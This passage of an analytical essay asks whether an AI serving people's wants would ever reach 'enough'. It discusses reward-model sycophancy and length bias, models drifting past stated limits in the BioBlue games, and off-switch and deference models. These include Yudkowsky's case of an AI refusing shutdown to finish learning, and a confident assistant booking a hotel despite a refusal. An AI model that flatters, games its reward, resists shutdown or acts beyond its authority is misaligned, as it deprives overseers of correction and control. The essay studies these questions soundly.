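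The models chose the wordier answer 60% of the time, and across all the features they disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs. The language models chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models were closer to people on flattery. The disagreement may arise partly because reward models exaggerate slight tendencies in their training data. When only one of two answers in those data contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54% of the time. In the test, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

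Reward models also favor agreement over accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of five reward models on questions they had judged correctly. When the user suggested a different answer, the models switched to it in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

A learned score that seems to rise endlessly with length or flattery is therefore poor evidence that people's desire for either is endless. These experiments also don't show that the scores would keep rising, because each pair included only one step up in length or flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which scores rose with length and then flattened beyond about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a learned score can level off without anyone imposing a cap. Some of the rise is also legitimate, since longer answers often contain more information. According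 to the same paper, a language model that learns to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or flattery also produces more of the other.

### Keeping to a known limit

A system may know the limit and still not keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple games of 100 steps. In one game, the model had to keep a randomly drifting quantity near a target by choosing how much to add at each step. It earned one point for every unit it added, but once the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded at this game.

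When the models had two such quantities to manage, they sometimes let one grow far above its target. In one game, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then let the second climb to more than 220 above its target. In another, it kept increasing the amount it added until one quantity was almost 11,000 too high. By then it was earning about 325 points a step from its additions and losing more than 100,000.

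In a different game, the model had ten units per step to divide between two goals, each with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten into the first goal from the 11th step on. By the end, a unit spent on the other goal would have earned about seven times as much. Explicitly telling the models to balance the goals improved their performance but did not eliminate the failures.

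These games are evidence about how the models behave, not about how they model human wants, because the instructions stated the limits. The models often respected those limits for dozens of steps before drifting. In the argument about precise models, a system does too much because it understands people correctly, whereas these models did too much despite a correct description of the task. As one possible explanation, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models began to copy their own earlier moves, which were all in the prompt. They ran each game ten times per model and published selected examples without overall failure rates, so it is unclear how common the problem was. Today's models are also far more capable than the ones they tested.

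Developers can also build limits into the way a system chooses its answers. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this with *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. Its method makes answers as helpful as possible, provided that their harmlessness score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers had GPT-4 judge answers sorted by a reward model's harmlessness score, which ran from −36 to 0. Over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher were judged harmless. The method beat an earlier one, which maximizes a weighted mix of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, by a margin of 22.3% on helpfulness, but it did worse on harmlessness.

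The result shows that a threshold on one goal can let a system do better on another, but not that people have a threshold at −12. The researchers chose that number, and nobody asked users whether up to one harmful answer in ten was acceptable. Harmlessness was also bound to level off in this test, because GPT-4 could only judge an answer harmless or not, and the share of harmless answers cannot exceed 100%. Once an answer is harmless enough, the method still maximizes helpfulness, which has no threshold.

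## Whether reflection would shrink or enlarge wants

People's behavior alone cannot show which of their requests are mistakes, so the designer of the town's AI system has to decide how far to correct those requests. The system could serve the residents' current wants or their *reflective wants*, which are what they would want after correcting errors and thinking for longer. Some philosophers expect that people who thought carefully would realize they need very little, which would undermine premise 3. Others expect that they would take up causes that could use any amount of money.

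### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for an AI system that serves reflective wants. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and calls this want Fred's *volition*.

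*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends the idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agree. It would weigh how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many hold it, so a firm preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a starting point, which the AI would replace if people's extrapolated wishes favored some other arrangement.

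Some corrections go well beyond facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to them as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it, as Fred would about the boxes. At a medium distance, they would agree only after a long education and much argument. At a long distance, they could not understand it at all. He also gives less weight to wants that contradict themselves, such as wanting a banana only until one has it. Someone who names a higher minimum income every time their income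 rises has a slightly similar want, so the procedure might discount it.

Knowing more could enlarge the residents' wants, if they learned there was lead in their pipes, or shrink them, if they learned that a rumor of lead was false. Yudkowsky did not predict which would be more common, and he discouraged other people from trying. He required people to donate to his institute before arguing on his mailing list about what the procedure would conclude. The rate started at $10 for 48 hours.

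### Wealth as a tool

The argument that reflection shrinks wants goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Politics*, he disagreed with the poet Solon, who had written that riches have no fixed bound. Aristotle argued that property is a set of tools for living well, and that no craft needs unlimited tools. A cobbler can use only so many awls, and a household only so many beds and cooking pots.

Aristotle contrasts managing a household with making money through trade. He argues that people practicing any craft pursue its goal as far as they can but need only limited means to reach it. A household manager needs only enough wealth for a good life, while a trader never has enough because wealth is the goal. Aristotle thinks people confuse the two because both use the same property. He says that those who keep accumulating money without limit are "intent upon living only, and not upon living well".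 If he is right, people who thought about what their money was for would want less of it.

Aristotle's own example of a craft without a limit, medicine, weakens his case about wealth. Doctors pursue health as far as they can, so if more money always buys a little more health, the amount of money that is useful has no limit either. A rich patient in Aristotle's time soon ran out of treatments worth buying, but in Hall and Jones's model extra spending always lengthens life a little.

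Aristotle might reply that a household manager, unlike a doctor, cares about health as one part of a good life. He does say that health is the household's business from one point of view and the doctor's from another. An AI system might then finish the household manager's job but never the doctor's. But people would still have to set the limit by deciding how much health a good life needs.

Epicurus traced endless wants to false belief. *Principal Doctrines, 15* contrasts natural wealth, which is limited and easy to get, with the boundless wealth that people pursue because of groundless opinions. If Epicurus is right, an AI that followed Yudkowsky's procedure and predicted what people would want if they knew more would find that their limitless wants had disappeared.

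Reflection would plausibly shrink some wants by correcting false beliefs. A man who thinks one more million will make him feel secure, and who thought the same about the last million, probably has a false belief that he could correct. It is harder to find a false belief behind a healthy 90-year-old woman's wish to live to 91. Epicurus would have looked for it in her fear of death, since he taught that death is nothing to us. But most people would not call removing that fear a correction of fact, and a designer who included it as one would be building Epicurus's philosophy into the system.

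The economist John Maynard Keynes made a different distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He thought the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbors have might soon be met, but not the wish to be above others, which rises with the general standard of living. He predicted that in a hundred years people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as rich, and that three hours of work a day might be enough for most of them.

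Keynes also expected a moral change. Once saving and investment had produced enough wealth, people would no longer have to admire the pursuit of money, and they would come to see the love of it for its own sake as a kind of illness. He thought many people would still chase wealth, but the rest would stop applauding them.

The British and American economies have since grown about as much as he predicted, but most full-time employees still work more than twice as long as he expected. That suggests people's needs were further from being met than he thought, or that those needs have grown, just as the minimum incomes people say they require have grown. These long hours aren't strong evidence about reflection, because people may work them to pay the rent or keep up with their neighbors without ever having thought about how much they need.

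Keynes wrote that a need is satisfied when people would rather put their further energies into something other than economic activity. This definition causes a bigger problem because that limit, like the laziness Yudkowsky and Soares describe, might vanish if an AI system did the work.

All three thinkers were writing mainly about wealth for oneself. Keynes adds that it will remain reasonable to pursue economic gains for others after it has stopped being reasonable to pursue them for oneself. The case that reflection enlarges wants begins with this exception.

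### What 200,000 birds are worth

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Officials were likely to estimate the damage partly by asking people how much they would pay to prevent such harm, so Exxon hired a team of economists to study whether these surveys give valid answers. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups of people at two shopping malls what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl. Later writers usually quote average answers of $80, $78 and $88.

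Many people see this as a plain error. If the death of one bird matters, the deaths of 200,000 matter more than the deaths of 2,000, and hardly anyone would deny that after seeing the two questions side by side. A person who corrected the error would care more as the numbers grew, and might give far more than $80.

But correcting the error doesn't determine how much they would give. Suppose a woman offers $80 to save 2,000 birds, or four cents a bird. At that price, she should offer $8,000 to save 200,000. If she instead starts by offering $88 to save 200,000 birds, or 0.044 cents each, she should offer only 88 cents to save 2,000. Her offers are proportional to the number of birds in both cases, but she values a bird about 90 times as highly in the first. A correction could therefore cut what she gives to a small rescue instead of raising what she gives to a large one.

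She may not have made an error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that people who answer such questions are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Someone who wants to have done their share may be finished after one donation, however many birds are at risk. Making that person's concern proportional to the number of birds would replace a want that has a limit with one that doesn't. Another person might be ashamed to learn that 198,000 extra deaths had made almost no difference to their answer, and welcome the change.

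Survey experts have questioned this evidence. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, agreed that some surveys get nearly the same answer for very different amounts of a benefit, but blamed the surveys' design rather than the respondents. Respondents may doubt that anyone will deliver the larger benefit, or treat a vaguely described program as a symbol of something bigger. They may also treat two different offers as the same. If a survey offers to buy a habitat to protect two endangered species, people may reason that buying it would protect all five species that live there.

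Carson, who had run such surveys himself, counted more than 30 tests that used separate groups of respondents and concluded that insensitivity is not typical. Kahneman had famously reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in the lakes of one small area. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that they would pay about 50% more.

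That difference is real but far from proportional to the number of lakes. Carson points out that economic theory doesn't require it to be. The theory generally requires only that people not pay less for more of something they want. A person who would give $80 for 2,000 birds and $120 for 200,000 meets that standard. So a correction that only makes people consistent need not make their wants grow in proportion to numbers. A designer who wants proportionality has to add the moral claim that every bird counts equally, however many others are at risk. Someone who cares mainly about whether a species survives would reject that claim, since 200,000 birds are a small fraction of North America's ducks and geese.

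Even someone whose concern grows in proportion to the number in need can run out of things to do, because there are only so many birds to rescue and about eight billion people to cure or feed. The want becomes open-ended if there is always some further way to improve those lives, or if the person also thinks it good to create new happy lives. Total utilitarians think it is good, because they judge the world by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. To them, the fall in American family size since the 19th century may have been an enormous loss, because it left fewer people to enjoy life. Someone who wants everyone alive to have a decent life, and sees no reason to create more people, can be satisfied with an enormous but finite amount of resources.

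### Where a large fortune would go

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe another way wants could become open-ended, one that doesn't depend on anyone correcting errors. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, they consider a future in which AI has made people millions or even billions of times richer. Most people have some wants, such as food and comfort, that quickly become less pressing as they spend more on them. They may also have wants whose returns fall slowly or not at all. Poor people spend on the pressing wants, but as people get richer, more of their spending goes to the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if people choose deliberately how to use vast resources, most of those resources will go to the wants whose returns fall most slowly.

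A simple version shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a person has W dollars, spends c on themselves and z on an open-ended want, and gets a total utility of

ln c + bz, with c + z = W.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and b is the utility of each dollar that goes to the open-ended want. Each extra dollar they spend on themselves adds 1/c, which falls as they spend more, while b stays constant. They should therefore spend on themselves until 1/c equals b, which happens at c = 1/b, and put the rest into the open-ended want. If b is one-millionth, they should stop spending on themselves at $1 million.

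| Money to spend | On oneself | On the open-ended want | Share to the open-ended want |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $1 million | $1 million | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $9 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $999 million | 99.9% |

With $100,000, this person gives nothing to the cause, because a dollar spent on themselves is worth ten times as much to them as a dollar spent on anything else. An AI system that learned from the choices of people with ordinary incomes could not distinguish this person from someone who doesn't care about the cause, even though this person would want to give away nearly all of a billion dollars. This is true even if the open-ended want is weaker. If b is ten times smaller, the person spends only $10 million of the billion on themselves and still gives 99% to the cause.

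The person would still like a second million for themselves, because ln c never stops rising, but they would rather spend it on the open-ended want. Their personal spending therefore stops at $1 million even though their personal wants are not satisfied. Because of the open-ended want, the corrections Aristotle and Epicurus recommend would also do little to limit the total. If the person learned to live well on $200,000, they would spend the other $800,000 on the open-ended want.

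The result depends on the assumption that the returns to the second want never fall. Suppose they fall in the same way as the returns to personal spending, so that total utility is ln c + a ln z, where a is the weight on the second want. The person then divides their money in the same proportion however rich they are. If a is 0.064, they put about 6% into the second want whether they have a million dollars or a trillion. So the same weak concern for others can lead someone to spend most of a fortune on others or only a small share of it, depending on which formula is right, and ordinary choices provide little evidence about that.

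The effect is similar when a system serves many people. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents and a trillion dollars to spend. All but one want only $10 million each, and the last has an open-ended want. Satisfying everyone else takes about $100 billion, which leaves about $900 billion for the last resident. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some hope in divisions like this. If most people wanted only a pleasant civilization in our own galaxy, they could have it and leave every other galaxy to a small group with larger ambitions. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, but the system would still keep working as far as it could reach.

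### What the rich do with their money

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that abundance would make people generous, and they use billionaires as a rough test. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return after inflation. They give away an estimated $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. The estimate assumes that billionaires give in proportion to their wealth. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so their share would be $40 billion to $50 billion. In a shorter account of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that billionaires give only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does.

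This counts against the table above and fits the version in which people give the same share at every level of wealth. But the comparison is loose, because the formulas ignore saving. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that giving makes up perhaps 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend. Some will also give more later or in their wills.

The missing 94% is ambiguous evidence about premise 3. People who put most of their income into becoming even richer do not look satisfied, and they resemble people Aristotle described. But some may reinvest only because they can't think of anything else they want, in which case their money accumulates because their wants have run out.

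MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that an open-ended want can be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies or have more shrines to themselves. Others might want bigger works of art than a rival has, which is Keynes's wish for superiority on a much larger scale. These examples weaken the hope that rich people will turn to good causes, but they support premise 3. An AI system whose principal wanted endless shrines could never finish, just like one whose principal wanted to help endless numbers of people.

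### Whether people would accept the result

A more serious difficulty for the enlarging case is that people may not want to follow their reflective selves. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. A person might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection they could no longer justify putting their partner ahead of strangers, and would spend the money on somebody else. Most people would still buy the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many would see their idealized selves as alien creatures whose advice they had no reason to take. They offer no survey to support this, but it is easy to believe when the advice is to give away 99.9% of one's money.

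Explaining the reasons might not help much. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to trying to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. People might also choose advisers, as politicians do, to help them pursue the views they already hold.

Reflection also wouldn't lead everyone to the same conclusions, and the longer people reflect, the further apart they may end up. They have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions, how much they care about consistency, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people who make these choices differently should end up agreeing, unless something outside them, such as an objective moral truth, leads them to the same view. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*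 compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. Giving the hunter the scientist's education might replace his wants rather than show him what he had wanted all along.

They do think long reflection with the help of very capable AI could make open-ended wants more common, but MacAskill is unsure what it would do to his own wants. If careful thinkers of every kind would converge on the same moral view, he expects reflection to give him cosmic-scale ambitions. If not, he expects his wants after reflection to stay closer to today's common sense.

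### Who chooses the correction

A designer could make reflection shrink or enlarge a person's wants by choosing which errors to correct. Suppose a resident wants a bigger house than her sister's and gives $80 a year to a bird rescue. Removing the rivalry would shrink her wants, and making her concern for birds proportional to their number would enlarge them. She might accept both changes as improvements, or neither. If the designer made only the first change, the system would build a smaller house, and if the designer made both, it would also spend the savings on birds.

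It therefore takes more evidence to show that reflection would leave people with limited wants than to show the opposite. Aristotle and Epicurus would have to be right about every want, including the want to help others, while in Yudkowsky and Soares's sum it is enough that one open-ended want remains after reflection.

How much this matters for premise 3 depends on which good people want. The argument that people always prefer a little more health and safety rests on their present wants, and only a correction as radical as Epicurus's view of death could overturn it. The argument about wealth depends far more on the correction. Many people already name a finite sum for their own ideal life, and Aristotle's correction would lower it. The desire for wealth becomes open-ended mainly when people value wealth for what it could do for others, want to outdo someone, or can keep using it to buy health.

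Yudkowsky thought that the programmers should have no more say in such matters than anyone else. He wanted the AI to refer the question back to humanity by asking how people would wish their wants to be corrected. But the AI needs a method for working out the answer, and the programmers have to choose it, because the reflective people it would consult don't exist yet. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the programmers must make this choice, and accepted that different starting methods might lead to different final answers.

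He set a much stricter rule for dealings between people. A helpful friend should not go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that. He wrote that people are too unreliable at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering for somebody's own good. In another essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He did not think the same precautions fit a very powerful AI, because it could predict far better than a friend and could also do far more damage by carrying out a foolish request.

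The stricter rule would still suit the town. The system could show the residents both versions of the bird question and let them decide which answer to change, if either. That would test the correction with little effort. But the rule would exclude corrections that people could accept only after years of study, and some of those might be right. Yudkowsky himself warns that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including parts of it that most people now regard as moral progress.

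He also suggested a compromise, in which people's distant reflective selves would have a strong power to say "stop" and a much weaker one to say "do this". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people in the far future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That might be a good reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. Later in the same essay he decided that this rule might not belong in the AI's starting design, because it could make necessary changes too hard. Under the rule, a prediction that the residents would someday want to save every bird on the continent could stop the town from draining a marsh, but it would be a weak reason to start saving them.

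## The reply from deference: people also want to decide for themselves

Suppose the residents wake up to find their AI system has replaced every pipe in town overnight, free and without any mess. The water is safer, and all of them would have voted for the work. Some would still be angry that nobody asked. An accurate model of what people want would predict that anger, so greater accuracy should make the system more reluctant to act without asking, even when it is sure people would like the result.

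This reply relies on *deference*, which means leaving a decision to the principal even when the system expects to decide well. The wish to decide might be one more want for the system to weigh against the others. Or the residents' right to decide might limit what the system may do, however much they would gain if it did more. Economists have tried to put a price on the wish to decide.

### What people pay to stay in control

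Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured how much money people give up to control their own earnings. Each participant looked briefly at quiz questions meant for her and others meant for an anonymous partner, and estimated the chance that each of them would answer correctly. She then chose between two $20 bets, one that paid if she got a particular question right and one that paid if her partner got a different question right. Her estimates let the researchers separate a desire for control from overconfidence. Given their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%, and on average gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

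Participants kept control mainly when it cost them little. An earlier draft of the paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) gives more detail, though its overall figures differ somewhat from the published ones. When participants' own chance of success was within ten percentage points of their partner's, they bet on themselves 66% of the time, compared with the 54% that their estimates implied. When the partner was more than 20 points likelier to succeed, they almost never bet on themselves. Of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule, 18 clearly paid for control, six paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither. But many of those 45 still preferred control when it cost nothing. Of the 26 who faced an exact tie, 19 bet on themselves every time.

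Other experiments find that people value control for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for separating the value of holding a decision right from the value of what it helps a person obtain. A large majority of their subjects valued the right beyond its practical benefits.

People in these experiments may have wanted something different from what the residents want. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) tested three possible motives in France and Japan: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. The quiz also measured something like self-reliance, since participants kept control by betting on their own answers. A resident who values self-reliance may want to fix the water herself, and a system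 that asks her permission and then does all the work would not let her do that.

Studies of algorithms are closer to the town's situation. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the prediction. This supports the claim that people want a say, but suggests that a very small say may satisfy them. If so, a system could satisfy the residents by letting them choose the color of the pumping station while it decided everything else.

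### A want that a large gain can outweigh

If people will give up only a limited amount to decide for themselves, a large enough gain can outweigh that wish. Suppose a resident would give up at most 15% of a plan's value to choose the plan herself. If her own plan is worth 90 and the system's is worth 100, she keeps the decision, because she loses only 10%. If the system improves its plan to 200, she hands the decision over, because keeping it would mean losing 55%. As the system becomes more capable, she hands over decisions more often.

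The prize was always $20, so the experiments also cannot show how the amount people will pay for control changes with the stakes. Participants in the 2012 draft gave up an average of between $0.62 and $1.19 per choice, depending on how the researchers estimated it. If people will pay only a fixed amount, $1.19 is negligible compared with a prize of $20,000. If they will pay a fixed share of the prize, the amount rises to $1,190, but a plan that is better by a larger share still outweighs it.

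However, people can keep control without giving up as much as they had to in the quiz. A participant could rely on herself only by giving up the chance to profit from her partner's knowledge, whereas a resident who approves the system's plan benefits from the plan and still makes the decision. Asking her takes some time and attention, but that is a much smaller loss than 15% of the value of a new waterworks.

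As Christiano warned, the time needed to consult people rises with the number of decisions. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes the council five minutes, the council needs 833 hours a day. A system that weighed the council's wish to decide against the time required would ask only about the few large decisions. But small decisions add up, and if no single filter is important enough to ask about, the system could install a hundred without asking.

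### Asking in order to learn

A system may also ask because it does not know what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes this in a simple model. A robot is considering an action but is unsure how much a human would like it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human approve it or switch the robot off. If the human is reasonably rational, the robot's uncertainty gives it an incentive to leave its off switch working.

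Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, where no booking is worth 0. If Rob books at once, the expected value is 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. If she says no, she gets 0. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18.

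The extra 8 comes entirely from the bookings Alice would refuse, which have a 40% chance of occurring and are worth −20 on average. If Rob learned enough about her to rule those out, he would gain nothing by asking. The table shows what happens as Rob's estimate becomes more precise while its average stays at 10.

| What the hotel might be worth to Alice | Value of booking at once | Value of asking first | Gain from asking |
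|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If asking doesn't bother Alice at all, Rob should ask as long as there is any chance that she would refuse. But if the interruption makes her one unit worse off, Rob should stop asking once the range has narrowed to about −8.6 to 28.6, even though a 23% chance remains that she doesn't want the room. So as Rob's model of Alice becomes more precise, Rob loses the reason to consult her well before being sure of the answer.

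Rob's reason to ask disappears sooner if Alice's answers can be mistaken. She might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or speak over a bad line. The more confident Rob is that it knows what she wants, the less error it can tolerate in her answers. With the original range of −40 to 60, her answers could be misleading up to 31% of the time before Rob did better by not asking. Neth also considers a more confident Rob, which thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Asking is then worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40, so Rob does better by not asking if Alice's answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time.

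If 2% of her answers were misleading, a confident Rob might still listen to her, since it would lose nothing by doing so, but it would book the hotel even if she said no. Neth finds this worrying when the action is permanent, and gives another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange. Designers could try to make Rob believe that people's answers are never misleading. Neth replies that such a system would be bad at tasks that require understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so developers would be unlikely to use it for important work.

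*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result in a version where the human first tells the robot something about their preferences. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

These models leave out any wish Alice has to decide for herself. Suppose she would lose three units if Rob booked without asking, even if she liked the hotel. When Rob knows that the room is worth between 5 and 15 to her, booking at once is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 10. Rob should ask even though it already knows she will say yes. Rob would have this reason to ask even if it had a perfect model of Alice, but the reason is only worth three units. If the last room will be gone before she answers, Rob should book it.

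### When the system has learned all it can

Yudkowsky thinks uncertainty is a poor basis for deference, because a system can plan to remove its uncertainty. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his disagreement with Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The center works on *assistance games*, in which an AI tries to maximize a person's utility function without knowing at first what it is.

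In the essay's example, an AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when its programmer rushes to switch it off, the AI infers that people don't want those. It could guess between the other two, with an even chance of being right, or shut down and let people pursue what they really want. If there were a million possibilities left instead of two, a guess would almost certainly be wrong, and shutting down looks much better.

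Yudkowsky points out that the AI could instead refuse to shut down, keep studying people until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. By the AI's own standards, this is better than shutting down. He calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. An AI that defers only in order to learn will stop deferring when it expects to learn nothing more. It can foresee that point, so it has a reason to protect itself from the off switch before then.

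Russell replies that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given it starting beliefs that ruled out the truth. He adds that if the AI ended up slightly wrong, people would still get at least 99.9% of what a perfect AI would have given them, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can yet state a learning rule that would get an AI close to what people want. The essay concludes that the two mainly disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that people can no longer correct.

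If the model ends up right, it is harder to criticize the AI for refusing to shut down, because the programmer trying to shut it down is making a mistake. Uncertainty might also be useful while systems still have a lot to learn. But designers still have to find a way to learn human wants that eventually gives the right answer.

The argument about "enough" starts with an AI that models people accurately, which is what Russell hopes for. He accepts that an AI certain of what the human will decide is indifferent between asking and acting. So even if he is right about everything else, uncertainty doesn't limit a system that completely understands the people it works for.

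A system might also stop asking while it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky notes that an AI stops investigating when it expects to find no more useful evidence, whether or not it is certain. If a resident stops at five filters and nothing she says or does can reveal whether she is contented or lazy, the system will stop asking without determining which, and act on its best guess.

### Deference as a limit on authority

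A real estate agent who is certain that a client would love a house still doesn't buy it for her, because the decision is hers. The agent leaves it to her without first calculating whether her pleasure in choosing outweighs the risk of losing the house.

In the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, agents generally have authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This usually includes the ordinary steps a task requires, so someone hired to sell a house can photograph it without asking. If an agent goes further, the principal can approve the act afterwards. If the principal doesn't, the agent may have to pay for the harm.

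The legal rule refers to what the principal wants, so a good model of wants is still useful, mainly for interpreting instructions. Suppose the residents tell their AI system to make the water safe. With a better model, the system might learn that they were thinking of lead as well as bacteria, and that they would hate to lose the trees on Main Street to a new pipe. It still would not have permission to lower the speed limit. If clean water made road safety more worthwhile, as in Hall and Jones's model, the system could tell the residents so but would have to wait for their answer.

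This version of deference is stronger because a large gain does not outweigh it. A plan worth 200 needs the residents' permission just as a plan worth 100 does, even if there is a 99% chance that they would give it. Premise 1, that the limit on the system's work is whatever its principals want, is then false, because the limit also depends on what they have authorized.

Authority limits what kind of work a system may do more easily than how much. An order to make the water safe clearly covers installing filters but not setting speed limits, yet it doesn't specify whether to install three filters or 99. Unless the residents add a budget or a number, the system needs another way to judge how much is reasonable, such as a limit on costs and side effects.

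*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally for replacing preferences with the norms of a role. People's preferences are often incomplete, and they change as people learn, get used to their circumstances or adopt new ways of life. An assistant that serves somebody for years therefore has to decide which of that person's preferences to follow, and it can't do so from the preferences alone. The paper proposes that a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, by standards that everyone affected has had a chance to negotiate.

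The paper also argues that developers already do something like this, although they call it learning preferences. People who rate a model's answers usually judge whether each one is truthful, harmless or faithful to the instructions. They are applying a standard for good assistance rather than reporting which answer they would like to receive.

According to the paper, a good assistant does not claim to be certain of what a person wants, or assume without good reason that their preferences in one setting hold in another. When someone must choose between options that are hard to compare, the assistant helps them make an informed choice without trying to optimize their life for them. It also considers other people, and may refuse to help someone harm them.

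This fits the residents' case imperfectly. Choosing between a career and a family is hard because neither is clearly better, but choosing between free, safer water and the water they have now may not be hard. If it isn't, respect for difficult choices gives the system no reason to hold back. The reason has to be that the residents are entitled to run their own town, even when the decision is easy.

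A person's role can also require more than their instructions do. If a doctor treating a sprained wrist noticed a suspicious mole and said nothing, most people would think badly of her. They would expect her to mention the mole but not to remove it without asking. Her role expands what she should tell the patient much more than what she may do without consent.

### What developers tell their models

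Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains both versions of deference. In the part on helpfulness, Askell and colleagues list users' autonomy, meaning their right to make decisions about their own lives, alongside their immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards and wellbeing. Claude is supposed to balance these. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a software bug fixed, it can object but should then fix it the user's way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

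The constitution treats human oversight of AI more like a limit. It asks Claude not to undermine checks on AI systems by people with legitimate authority, such as an instruction to stop, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. During the current period of AI development, this generally takes priority over Claude's other ethical principles. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to treat the order of priorities as completely strict, but they want its commitment to oversight to withstand clever arguments and mistakes in its values.

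The important demand here is that confidence should make no difference. Rob stops deferring when it becomes confident, whereas a system that followed this rule would not resist being stopped, however well it understood people. But accepting an order to stop is a weaker requirement than asking before starting. The town's system could obey every order to stop and still install filters without asking, until somebody noticed and told it to stop.

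Other developers have moved toward treating deference as a limit. OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a rule against treating a forecast of a user's decision as the decision itself, which is close to the agency rule. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail at a task before they work around the rules. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

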